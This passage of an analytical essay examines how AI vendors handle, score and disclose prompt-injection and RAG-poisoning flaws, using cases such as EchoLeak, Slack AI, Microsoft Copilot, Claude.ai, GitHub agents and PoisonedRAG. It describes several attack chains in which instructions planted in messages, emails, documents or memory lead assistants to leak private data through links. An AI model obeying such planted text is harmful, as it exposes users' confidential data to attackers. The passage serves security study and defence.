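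These numbers are small, and if one vendor changed its mind, the figure for prompt injection would move by seven percentage points. Still, vendors seem readier to accept a flaw when the policy names the harm rather than the attack technique. EchoLeak would fit under either "prompt injection" or "improper access to data", so a researcher with a similar finding has good reason to begin the report with the stolen email and then explain the injection.

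Knowledge-base poisoning is harder to classify. If a planted document makes an assistant give a false delivery date, the researcher may report it as data poisoning, a category that vendors nearly always accept. But policies often use that term for tampering with a model's training data, and the vendor's staff may see only a wrong answer and classify it as hallucination.

In the sample studied by Piao and colleagues, Google gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing all of them may be impossible. The second reason applies equally to prompt injection, which Google accepts, so the first must be the main one. Judging attacks by whose session they affect makes sense for indirect prompt injection, where the victim is not the attacker. It works badly for the extraction of stored text, which happens entirely in the attacker's own session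 but harms someone else. A vendor that applied this test mechanically could reject a report of a real leak.

Companies also differ in which attacks their bug bounties cover. According to Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 for "universal" jailbreaks that could expose weaknesses in high-risk areas, while Google's programme for abuse-related flaws covered prompt attacks but excluded jailbreaks.

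The policies' other exclusions are familiar from ordinary software, but some cause more trouble here. Eight vendors excluded flaws without a demonstrable security impact, seven excluded behaviour they expect from a model, and five excluded flaws that nobody can reproduce reliably. An employee who tries an unreliable attack a few times may not see it work and may then close an accurate report.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors (17%) proactive because these vendors tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage reports of these flaws, and another 29 add AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The last eight, which include OpenAI and GitHub, direct at least some AI issues to a separate address and pay nothing for reports sent there.

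The largest group, 115 vendors (44%), is silent: they accept security reports but their policies don't mention AI. This doesn't mean that they refuse AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy never mentions the subject. The other 103 vendors (39%) are restrictive, but 96 of these are the companies with no channel at all, and only seven explicitly turn AI reports away. (The 46 proactive vendors and these seven make 53 whose policies address AI, rather than 48, so the boundaries between the groups are approximate.)

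The study's data end in August 2025, and the policies were changing quickly. At least twenty companies updated their rules on AI in 2024, compared with seven in 2023.

A report can be in scope and still not lead to a fix. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts more than 140 reports about generative AI products in the year after the company began paying for them in October 2023. About one in six led a product team to change something, close to the rate for Google's bounties in general. Since then, researchers have started using AI to find bugs, and vendors have far more reports to read. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 the year before, and that Apple has capped how many bugs one researcher can file. The extra volume gives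 staff more reason to close a report that doesn't make its harm obvious.

### Rating the severity

Slack's security team took five days in August 2024 to decide that a report about Slack AI did not show a vulnerability. Slack AI answers employees' questions from their company's messages. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes it as a RAG-style search over the public and private data a user can see. The security firm PromptArmor found that someone with an account in a company's workspace could plant instructions in a public channel. If a colleague asked about something in a private channel, the search could return the planted message along with the private one. The model would then write a link containing the private information, and clicking the link would send that information to the attacker.

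According to the timeline in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August, and Slack asked for more information the next day. PromptArmor sent videos and screenshots and told Slack that it planned to publish, because it considered the flaw severe and because Slack AI had just begun to use uploaded files as well as messages, which gave attackers another possible way in. After another exchange on 16 August, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information requested in the first video had been in a public channel, and that letting every member search public channels was "intended behavior".

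PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August. In a notice dated the following day, Slack (2024) said it had deployed a patch on 20 August and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The notice described a risk that, "under very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an account in the workspace could phish users for certain data. When SC Media asked whether this was the flaw PromptArmor had found, Slack did not directly confirm it, although the notice refers to a researcher's blog post from the same day.

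Slack's point about public channels was reasonable, since they exist so that everyone can search them. PromptArmor objected to what happened when one prompt combined public and private messages. A reviewer who checked the permissions on each message would have found nothing wrong, because the employee was allowed to read both. Slack's comment about the video also suggests that PromptArmor's demonstration was less clear than its written account, and PromptArmor praised Slack's team for responding promptly and trying to understand the problem. But Slack patched the product one day after calling the evidence insufficient, most likely because publication led it to reconsider.

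PromptArmor's timing is harder to defend. It published six days after its first report, whereas CERT/CC would have allowed 45. It argued that users needed to know so that they could change their settings, but the setting it recommended stops Slack AI from reading files, and the attack it had demonstrated used ordinary messages. It hadn't tested an attack that used files.

Rehberger had a similar disagreement with Microsoft over Microsoft 365 Copilot that year, but handled it differently. According to *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he reported on 17 January 2024 that Copilot could write characters that users can't see, which an attacker could use to hide data in a link. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that the severity would not be low if the problem were part of a longer attack, and got no response.

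On 10 February he filed a new report that demonstrated the whole attack. Instructions in an email or shared document made Copilot search for other messages, hide what it found in a link, and invite the user to click. His demonstration took sales figures. Microsoft opened an internal case three days after the report, and in March he sent a version that stole login codes.

Rehberger's account is the only source for Microsoft's side, but Microsoft's first decision is defensible. Invisible characters don't leak anything by themselves, and a vendor that rated every component by the worst attack it might contribute to would have to call almost everything critical. But attacks on RAG products usually combine several minor faults, and Rehberger got a serious response only after he had built a complete tool for stealing email. Vendors that insist on proof of impact therefore encourage researchers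 to build the kind of working attack that would do the most damage if it became public.

In April, Rehberger told Microsoft that he intended to present the attack at a conference, and he agreed when Microsoft asked him to wait until the end of May. The fix was still unfinished in mid-May, but by 2 July he had noticed that his demonstration no longer worked. Microsoft reviewed a draft of his post and raised no concerns. He presented the attack on 24 August, just over seven months after his first report.

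When vendors publish a severity score, it usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, which counts as "critical", while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which counts as "high". Under the CVSS formula, two people could agree on everything EchoLeak did and still give it scores 1.8 points apart.

Version 3.1 of CVSS adds two values, one for how easy the flaw is to exploit and one for the damage. An attack that works over the internet, with no account, no special conditions and no action by the victim, gets about 3.9 for ease. If it fully exposes confidential data but does no other harm, it gets about 3.6 for damage, and the total is 7.5. The scorer must also judge whether the damage reaches past the faulty component into something under separate control. If it does, the formula gives the damage more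 weight and multiplies the total by 1.08. If the same attack reaches that far and also lets the attacker alter data to a limited extent, the damage value is about 4.7 and the total is (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or about 9.3.

Other combinations of answers could produce the same two scores, but separate control is hard to judge for any RAG product. Copilot was allowed to read the employee's mailbox, so one scorer might reasonably conclude that the damage stayed within Copilot, while another might treat the mailbox as a separate system that Copilot had exposed.

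CVSS also lowers the score if the victim has to do something, such as the one click SearchLeak needed. If EchoLeak had needed a click but been otherwise identical, its score would have been 6.5 instead of 7.5, or 8.2 instead of 9.3. That reduction seems large when the click is on a genuine Microsoft link, which employees have little reason to distrust. The formula is also crude about reliability. It has two settings for whether an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and neither describes a model that follows a planted instruction one time in twenty.

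### Telling the public after a fix

Once a vendor has changed the product, it decides whether to publish an advisory and assign a CVE. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, found injection flaws in three AI agents that work inside GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. An automated workflow gives these agents text from a code repository, such as the title of a proposed change or a comment, so they don't search for documents as RAG products do. But they have the same underlying weakness, and Guan used it to make them reveal passwords and keys belonging to the repository's owner.

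Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the findings and paid bounties, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Google paid $1,337. GitHub paid $500 and said that the work had "sparked some great internal discussions", but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that GitHub had at first called it a known issue that it could not reproduce. Anthropic received its report in October 2025, and the following month it raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, near the top of the scale, and paid $100.

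Anthropic, Google and GitHub had not published advisories or assigned CVEs when the press reported the story in April 2026, though Anthropic had edited a security section of its documentation. GitHub's position has some logic, because a company that regards a weakness as a permanent feature of the design has no fix to announce. Anthropic and Google, however, did change their products. Anthropic stopped its agent from using one tool, and Google added warnings to the model's standing instructions. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, although he had not attempted a full bypass.

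The lack of a notice matters because some customers have to install these changes themselves. The model runs on the vendor's servers, but the program that connects it to GitHub runs in the customer's workflow, and customers often "pin" that program, meaning they stay on one specified version. Guan told Lyons (2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*) that he knew for certain some users were pinned to a vulnerable version. Companies find outdated programs like these with scanners that look for CVEs.

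Google has since published an advisory for a flaw in Gemini CLI, the program behind its GitHub agent, and scored the flaw 10.0. Elad Meged of the security firm Novee found it separately from Guan. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged describes attacking the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. Google's software failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. The advisory shows that Google will give public notice of a flaw in an AI agent, at least when part of the ordinary software has plainly failed.

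Anthropic paid Meged bounties over several rounds. He says each patch closed the hole he had reported but also showed him where to look for the next one. He objects that bounties let a company handle each flaw separately and consider it closed without changing the design that produced it, though he doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith or careless work. He preferred Google's description of its change as an update to the "trust model", because that names the general problem.

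Meged's experience also weakens one possible argument for fixing such flaws quietly, that attackers won't hear about a flaw the vendor never announces. When the vendor distributes the software, an attacker can learn about the flaw from the patches, as Meged could. A busy customer who has pinned an old version probably won't read them, so a quiet fix mainly keeps the news from the vendor's own customers.

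The Next Web attributes the missing advisories to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. The rules are unsettled, but the same article mentions three CVEs for another Anthropic tool, and Microsoft has assigned CVEs to EchoLeak, SearchLeak and a set of flaws that Rehberger reported in late 2025. Those last flaws, which share the identifier CVE-2026-24299, are a useful comparison with Guan's because Microsoft owns GitHub. Microsoft finished fixing them in the same month that GitHub paid Guan and issued no CVE or advisory.

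Rehberger's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, published on Embrace The Red, describes two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The first was in a new preview pane that displayed web pages written by the model. The pane removed outside images but still let the browser request other kinds of material from outside servers, and those requests could carry private data. The second fault let a planted document write instructions into Copilot's long-term memory. Together, the faults allowed one document to keep leaking data from later conversations.

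He reported the preview flaw on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft reproduced it on 12 November. A week later he sent a demonstration of the complete attack. Microsoft paid him on 17 December and finished the fix on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the first report. Microsoft had told him that the memory flaws were fixed in December. He submitted five reports in all, so a product's CVE count is a poor guide to how many flaws researchers have found in it.

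Rehberger's flaws got a CVE and Guan's did not, and it is hard to find a principle that justifies this. In both cases an outsider's text steered the model and private data got out. One difference is that Microsoft could point to a component, the preview pane, that should have blocked a request and didn't. Google's advisory for Gemini CLI fits this pattern. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that an AI flaw is more likely to get a public notice if the vendor can describe it as an ordinary software bug.

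Customers of a fully hosted product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, have nothing to install, but they still need an advisory to find out whether anyone attacked them before the fix. They need to know which feature was at fault and for how long, so that they can search their records for the right period. Microsoft's notices for EchoLeak and SearchLeak were little use for this, and Slack's was no better. A company whose employees had kept passwords in private channels learned from Slack's notice that Slack had no evidence of theft, but not when the exposure began or what a suspicious answer would look like.

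Some damage also outlasts the fix. A stolen password or key works until its owner replaces it, and planted memories can persist, as with CoSnitch. Rehberger notes that, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory did not appear in administrators' audit logs. Someone would therefore have to look through the memories themselves to find a planted instruction, and nobody is likely to do that unless a notice prompts them to.

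Companies that build a vendor's assistant into their own websites need to know too. Rehberger found that the addresses from which the browser could load material varied with the page where Copilot was running, so the assistant could be safer on one page than on another. The vendor can fix its own servers but not the security settings of a customer's web page. He argues that vendors should tell customers plainly which protections the page has to provide.

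Other vendors can also learn from a detailed notice, since many make similar products. In 2024 Rehberger asked Microsoft how it had stopped his first Copilot attack, so that the rest of the industry could benefit. He says he never got an answer.

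## How much of an attack to publish, and when

Microsoft could have told Rehberger only which part it had changed, or explained fully how the change worked. Researchers who write up an attack can also choose how much to disclose, and when. They can announce a flaw months before they explain it, explain it without releasing a working exploit, or tell some people weeks before others.

### Levels of detail

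Suppose a researcher finds a flaw like EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email makes an AI office assistant send out private data. The table lists seven levels of detail the researcher could publish, from least to most, and what four kinds of reader would gain from each.

| What the researcher publishes | Customer | Another vendor | Defence researcher | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notice that a flaw exists | A reason to watch for a fix | Little, unless its product uses the affected one | A start date for measuring delays | A product to examine |
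| The effect | An idea of which data is at risk | A reason to check for the same harm | A harm to study | A reason to think the search is worthwhile |
| The failed component | A feature to switch off and records to search | A part of its own product to test | Evidence of where defences fail | A much shorter search |
| The general method | Little more, without security staff | Enough to try the attack on itself | A type of attack to design against | Often enough to rebuild the attack, given some skill |
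| A redacted demonstration | Proof that the risk is real | Evidence to show its managers | Evidence, but nothing to repeat | Confirmation that the method works |
| Working code or text | A test of whether its own copy is safe | A ready-made test | A way to compare defences | A usable attack on anything unfixed |
| An automated tool | Cheap, repeated testing | A check to run after every update | Tests across many products | Many attempts with little skill |

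Customers have most of what they need once they know which component is affected, because they can switch off a feature or look for signs of an attack. Further detail mainly helps those who run their own copy and want to test it. With older software, a researcher can describe the general method but withhold the code, and expect this to slow most attackers down.

Blacking out the text in a screenshot of an attack may not protect a RAG product much, because someone who reads that an assistant obeys instructions in email can try writing such an email. Other details are harder to guess. To repeat EchoLeak, for example, an attacker also needed to know that a Teams service on Microsoft's permitted list would fetch outside pages.

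These details also stay useful for different lengths of time. Once Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, knowing about it no longer helped anyone attack Copilot, though it gave other vendors a reason to check their own permitted lists. Wording that gets past a classifier may still work on another company's assistant. It therefore makes sense to publish the repaired web bug in full and describe the injection only in general terms. Defence researchers need real attack texts to test a classifier, but the finder can share those privately.

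An automated tool is unusually useful to defenders here, because checking a fix can take hundreds of attempts. Attackers also benefit from being able to repeat attempts easily, especially if the vendor doesn't limit how often one account can try.

Even a notice without technical details gives attackers some information. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which weakens embargoes in open-source projects. How much a notice reveals depends on the product. Attackers already assume that Microsoft 365 Copilot has flaws, so they learn almost nothing from a notice that someone has reported one. A notice that names a small open-source document-search library helps them more, because they may have only a few thousand lines of code to search.

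### Deadlines and early notices

Under the "90+30" rule that Google's Project Zero adopted in 2021, a vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw. If it misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details. If it fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it. For example, if a vendor finishes on day 80, the details stay private until day 110. The extra month helps people who run a self-hosted RAG tool, because they have to install the fix themselves, but it does little for users of a hosted one, which the vendor updates for them.

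On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of publicly announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Each announcement names the vendor and product and gives the report date and the disclosure deadline. Tim Willis of Project Zero wrote that, until the deadline, the team would withhold technical details, proof-of-concept code and anything else that might materially help someone find the flaw. Big Sleep, a bug-finding project that Project Zero runs with Google DeepMind, joined the trial.

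The purpose was to shorten the wait before users can install a fix. Project Zero had been studying chips and the software that controls them, where one company writes a fix and another has to build it into a product. The second company may be slow to do this, and Willis hoped an early notice would prompt it to ask about the fix. Many self-hosted RAG products depend on suppliers in the same way. A firm that builds its assistant on an open-source search library can use a notice about the library to plan for an update and set aside time to test it.

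Willis accepts that for vendors with nobody downstream, the notice may only bring "unwelcome noise", but says they are a minority of those Project Zero reports to. The vendor of a fully hosted assistant is close to this case. If Aim had followed the same practice with EchoLeak, customers would have learned in early 2025 that Copilot had an unfixed flaw of unknown severity, and could have done little except stop using it. A notice that also mentioned outside email would have been more useful, but attackers would have learned from it where to start.

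In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors from the trial, consistent with his 2007 essay, but worried that a notice without any indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also objected that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when Project Zero reduces confidence in a competitor's product. A reader, Ian McKellar, commented on the post that half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products. If his count is right, Google seems to apply the policy to itself, though it still chooses which products to examine.

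Willis hoped that by 2025 the mere existence of a flaw no longer alarmed people. Fifteen months later, early news of two flaws in the programming language PHP caused considerable alarm, though people also knew that those flaws were critical.

### Telling some people first

PHP runs about 70% of websites by some estimates. Its two flaws were memory bugs unrelated to RAG or prompt injection, but the response to them shows what happens when researchers disclose a flaw in stages.

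Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, had known of the underlying problem since 2024 but had found no way to exploit or fix it. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools at the Foundation's request. One of its researchers identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI's own researchers did so the same day. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* adds that another security firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both flaws. Since several groups had found these flaws, an attacker could plausibly have been the next to find them.

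PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, while OpenAI and its partners helped prepare protections for the day of release. OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan based on the experience, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
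2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company, for example, might test a temporary block.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The plan also gives some organisations more detail than others. One might get only the traces that an attack leaves in network records, while another gets a working exploit. Who hears early depends on each organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. They and their partners would revisit the timetable if attackers used the flaw, if a leak or a public patch revealed it, or if delays in fixing it increased the risk to users.

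The PHP embargo lasted about ten weeks and failed two days before the planned release on 22 October. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) calls the process in some ways a model of cooperation until it broke down. A consultant who posted the news on Hacker News later apologised and said they hadn't known of an embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the consultant's contact had said there was none, and that the contact's source had said the same. Other leaks were circulating, and the Foundation moved the release a day earlier.

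The security company Chainguard then published a fix more than six hours before even the new time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but told POLITICO that attackers were already using the flaw. Others disputed this, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*. Lorenc also said that how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo is a grey area. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that the EU's computer emergency team warned on the day of the release that proof-of-concept exploits had begun to circulate. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* adds that the patch gave attackers a guide to exploiting the flaw, and that security agencies advised anyone who couldn't install it at once to go offline.

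Some of this risk comes from the number of people who know. If each of *n* organisations has a probability *q* of leaking, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With an illustrative 1% risk each, 20 organisations give an 18% chance of a leak and 100 give 63%. Telling more organisations therefore raises the risk even if each one is careful. The Hacker News post also shows that people can hear the news without hearing that they should keep it secret.

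Staged notification could also give vendors of similar assistants early warning of an attack like EchoLeak. Few companies make the largest assistants, so the first group notified could be small. But these companies compete and may not want to reveal unfixed flaws to each other or wait for each other's repairs. PHP had maintainers who could decide who was told and when, but nobody has that authority over assistants in general. The method therefore suits a specific fault that several products share, such as an unsafe way of opening links, better than the underlying weakness.

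### Publishing with two flaws still open

On 18 March 2026, the security firm Oasis published an attack on Anthropic's assistant, Claude.ai, that combined three flaws, one of which Anthropic had fixed. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) explains that a link to the chat page could fill in a prompt containing instructions the user couldn't see. The separate environment where Claude runs code blocked most outside connections but allowed one to Anthropic's own service, which could carry data to another customer's account. Anthropic's website would also forward visitors to any address, so a search advertisement could show a genuine Anthropic address and take people somewhere else.

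Together, these flaws let a stranger obtain material from a user's past conversations, which Claude can search. The user only had to follow the link and press Enter. Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw, and Luz wrote that the other two flaws were "currently being addressed". TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reported that two fixes were still in progress. Oasis updated its post on 27 May without changing Luz's sentence, so either the work was still unfinished or nobody had revised the wording.

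There is a reasonable case for publishing at that point. The repair broke the attack at its first step, and Oasis had reported everything to Anthropic, whose responsiveness Luz praises. But the route for data was still open, and the post explained how it worked. Anyone who found another way to give Claude hostile instructions, perhaps in a web page or document, could try to use it. Luz's full technical report, *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, carries the same date.

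Customers didn't need this much detail to follow the post's advice, which was to list the AI tools they use, remove unnecessary permissions, warn staff about links that fill in prompts, and set rules for what AI agents may do. The warning about advertisements was also useful, but Oasis could have given it without explaining the fault in the website. It could have published the repaired flaw in full and described only the effects of the other two until Anthropic had fixed them. In the post, Oasis doesn't say when it reported the flaws to Anthropic or whether a deadline had passed. If Anthropic had already had several months to fix them, the case for publishing everything would be stronger.

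### Company posts and academic papers

Posts like this one describe a live product on a particular date, with the vendor's filters in place. They are good evidence that an attack was possible, but they seldom include its success rate, and outsiders can't repeat the attack once the vendor has fixed the product. Security firms also have a commercial reason to name a famous product and give the attack a memorable name. Oasis, for example, ends its post by promoting its product for controlling AI agents.

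Academic papers more often study an attack method. Researchers build a copy of a RAG system, measure how often the attack succeeds, and release code so that others can check the result. They may therefore publish more usable material than a security firm does, though it isn't aimed at one company's customers. PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues' study of knowledge-base poisoning, is an example, and its code is public.

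In the paper's threat model, the attacker can plant a few texts that support a false answer but can't read the rest of the store. The team tested attackers who knew nothing about the retriever and attackers who had a full copy of it. They justified the second case partly by Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret.

The paper's headline success rate is about 90%. Attackers who didn't know the retriever succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across three question sets and eight language models. The attack also worked on a chatbot the team built from 21 million Wikipedia passages. It succeeded less often against an agent that could search several times before answering, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets.

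Several conditions limit how far these figures apply to deployed products. Each set contributed 100 questions with short factual answers, and an attack counted as a success if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. More important, the system gave the model five passages per question, the same number the attacker had planted. On one set, when the attacker didn't know the retriever, 96% of the passages that reached the model were planted. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, so that genuine ones got through.

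Zou and colleagues suggest getting the texts into a store by editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages or using an insider, but these methods won't work equally well on every product. Companies that sell security testing quote the 90% figure, sometimes with caveats. Barlow (2026), in *RAG and ruin*, a post for the bug bounty company Intigriti, adds that the result comes from one experimental set-up and doesn't guarantee that five texts can poison every company's system. Zenity's demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot is better evidence that poisoning can work on a deployed product, but one demonstration can't show how often it would.

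Releasing the code probably gave attackers little beyond what was already in the paper. The team needed only about two GPT-4 requests on average to produce each planted text, so a competent reader could quickly rebuild the simpler version of the attack. The code doesn't help with the harder task of getting texts into someone else's store. Defence researchers gain more from it because they can test their defences against the same attack and compare results.

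### What conferences ask of authors

PoisonedRAG appeared at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, which told authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their code and data by default or explain why they couldn't. The 2025 call for papers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy was more specific about vendors. Its committee considered giving them 45 to 90 days' notice before publication consistent with an author's ethical obligations, and expected authors to describe what they had done, or planned to do, about any vulnerability they had found. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has asked authors about harmful uses of their work and about safeguards when they release risky models or data, but has not set a notice period for vendors. Organisers revise these rules from year to year.

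A notice period makes sense when a vendor can use it to prepare a fix. PoisonedRAG exploits a weakness in a design that thousands of organisations use, and no single vendor can repair it for all of them. Researchers who publish such an attack have to decide whether to warn the makers of popular RAG libraries, the model vendors or nobody in particular, and how long to wait when no fix is expected. They could give the library makers 90 days to publish advice on who should be able to add documents to a store, then release the code. The 2025 rules allowed this but did not clearly require it, and because USENIX preferred sharing, researchers had to justify keeping their code private.

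## The argument that publication improves defences

People who say that disclosure spurs defences may be making any of four claims. Publishing an attack might pressure the vendor to fix the flaw, let other vendors check their own products, let customers limit what a system can read, or give defence researchers realistic attacks to test against. Any of these could be true without the others. Conferences that ask authors to share attack code rely on the fourth, because they expect other researchers to use the code to build better defences.

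The evidence also has to be about publication in particular, because a vendor that fixes a flaw after a private report might have fixed it even if the researcher had never published.

### Pressure on the vendor

The best evidence that publicity speeds up repairs comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosing a flaw made a vendor that had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day.

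Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) had put the increase at 137% in a conference version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, and calculated that immediate disclosure brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. The two figures would be consistent if, for example, a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day and so took 50 days on average. Raising that chance by 137%, to about 4.7%, would cut the average to about 21 days.

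Vendors were also slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The team thought this might be because CERT/CC worked more closely with vendors and analysed each flaw, so a good coordinator may speed up repairs too.

This evidence is observational, and flaws that become public early may differ from those that stay private. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that the team had released, and found that public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The blogger suggested that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. He then fitted a model to allow for severity, but it explained little of the variation, and he seems to have read its main result backwards. His post is therefore a good reason to be careful about the size of the effect, but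 it doesn't settle the question.

CERT/CC's 45-day rule also complicates the comparison, because vendors knew that many of the private flaws in its records would soon be public. For those flaws, the study compares immediate disclosure with disclosure a few weeks later. Permanent secrecy might have led to slower repairs than either.

Publicity may have a similar effect on vendors of hosted AI products. Slack, for example, patched its assistant on the day PromptArmor published. But Arora and colleagues measured how soon patches came out, not how well they worked. For a RAG product, the fastest response may be a rule that blocks one pattern of text. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that Google can make such "point fixes" by changing a configuration, which is quicker than retraining a model. A vendor under pressure could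 make a point fix in a day and announce it, even though the attack would still work with different wording.

Publicity also does less to improve defences if the vendor doesn't accept that its product is flawed. According to the security firm Checkmarx, Microsoft did not commit to fixing a leak in Copilot Chat that resembled EchoLeak, because it didn't consider the leak a vulnerability. Vendors and researchers could disagree about flaws in older software too, but a program that overwrites its own memory is plainly broken in a way that an assistant following a request is not.

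EchoLeak is weak evidence that publication pushes vendors to fix flaws, since Aim published only after Microsoft had finished the repair. The prospect of publication may have sped up the repair, as Schneier would expect, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell how long it would have taken otherwise.

### What other vendors learn

Eight of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey coordinated in some way with other organisations, but a finder who wants every affected vendor to know about a flaw still has to tell each one or publish it.

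Google provides the clearest evidence that vendors read what others publish. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) came out two days after Aim's report on EchoLeak and mentions the attack by name. Google's security team wrote that the Gemini assistant does not display images from external URLs, so EchoLeak's method of sending data out would not work there. Publication let Google compare its product with a competitor's failure and reassure its customers, but it did not cause Google to add the protection, which Gemini already had.

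Gavish describes a regular process at Google. Staff follow social media, blogs and press reports for new attacks, reproduce them, and record them in an internal catalogue with someone responsible for each. Software then generates variations on the attacks. Google uses some of these to train its detectors and keeps others for testing. In the tests, it runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with a defence on and then off.

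This is a documented use of published attacks, and it goes further than copying a rival's fix. But Gavish doesn't name a specific change that came from a public report. Published attacks are also only one of four sources for the catalogue, alongside Google's human testers, its automated testing and its bug bounty. Google could still find many of the same flaws without them.

Microsoft (2025) attributes one of its defences to a private report from Rehberger, which described a way to leak data through images. Microsoft responded by blocking the method outright, and then blocked other routes, including certain untrusted links. Rehberger's later publication may have helped other vendors make the same change, but Microsoft's account is evidence that reporting flaws improves defences, and only indirect evidence that publishing them does.

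Other statements show only that one event followed another. In a post about attackers who plant instructions in an assistant's memory, Microsoft wrote that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. Its engineers may have used those reports to build a defence, or a routine model update may have changed the behaviour by accident.

Public catalogues of attacks have a similar limitation. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. These give developers shared names for attacks and a list of things to check. Reddy and Gujral, for example, matched each step of EchoLeak to an OWASP category and to the US government's standard security controls,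 and a company could use those matches when reviewing a similar assistant. But a catalogue entry records only that an attack exists. Showing that the entry improved a defence would require finding a product change that developers made because of it.

### What customers can change

The simplest of the four claims is that a customer who learns that a stranger's email can steer an assistant may be able to stop the assistant from reading outside email.

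Microsoft lets administrators label sensitive files and set a policy that prevents Copilot from summarising them. It calls access limits like these deterministic, meaning that they hold even when the model follows a planted instruction. A classifier only makes a successful attack less likely. Microsoft advises organisations that build AI agents to assume that some injections will succeed, to give agents as few privileges as possible, and to remove those privileges after each use.

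None of this advice depends on a particular published attack. File labels also protect against ordinary mistakes, such as an employee sharing a folder too widely, and Microsoft doesn't link them to any researcher's report in its account. The measure most closely linked to a published attack is the option to keep outside email away from Copilot, which Microsoft may have introduced with its EchoLeak patches. If so, customers got that option because Aim reported the flaw, and Aim's publication showed them why they might want to use it.

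Publication gives customers the chance to protect themselves, but we lack evidence that they take it. Microsoft does not say how many organisations use its controls, or how many adopted them after reading about an attack. An administrator might read about EchoLeak, see that Microsoft has fixed it, and change nothing.

### Testing defences against real attacks

A researcher who builds a defence needs attacks to test it on, and published ones are the easiest to get. Researchers usually collect known attack texts, run them all against the defence, and report the percentage that succeed. This method makes a defence look stronger than it is.

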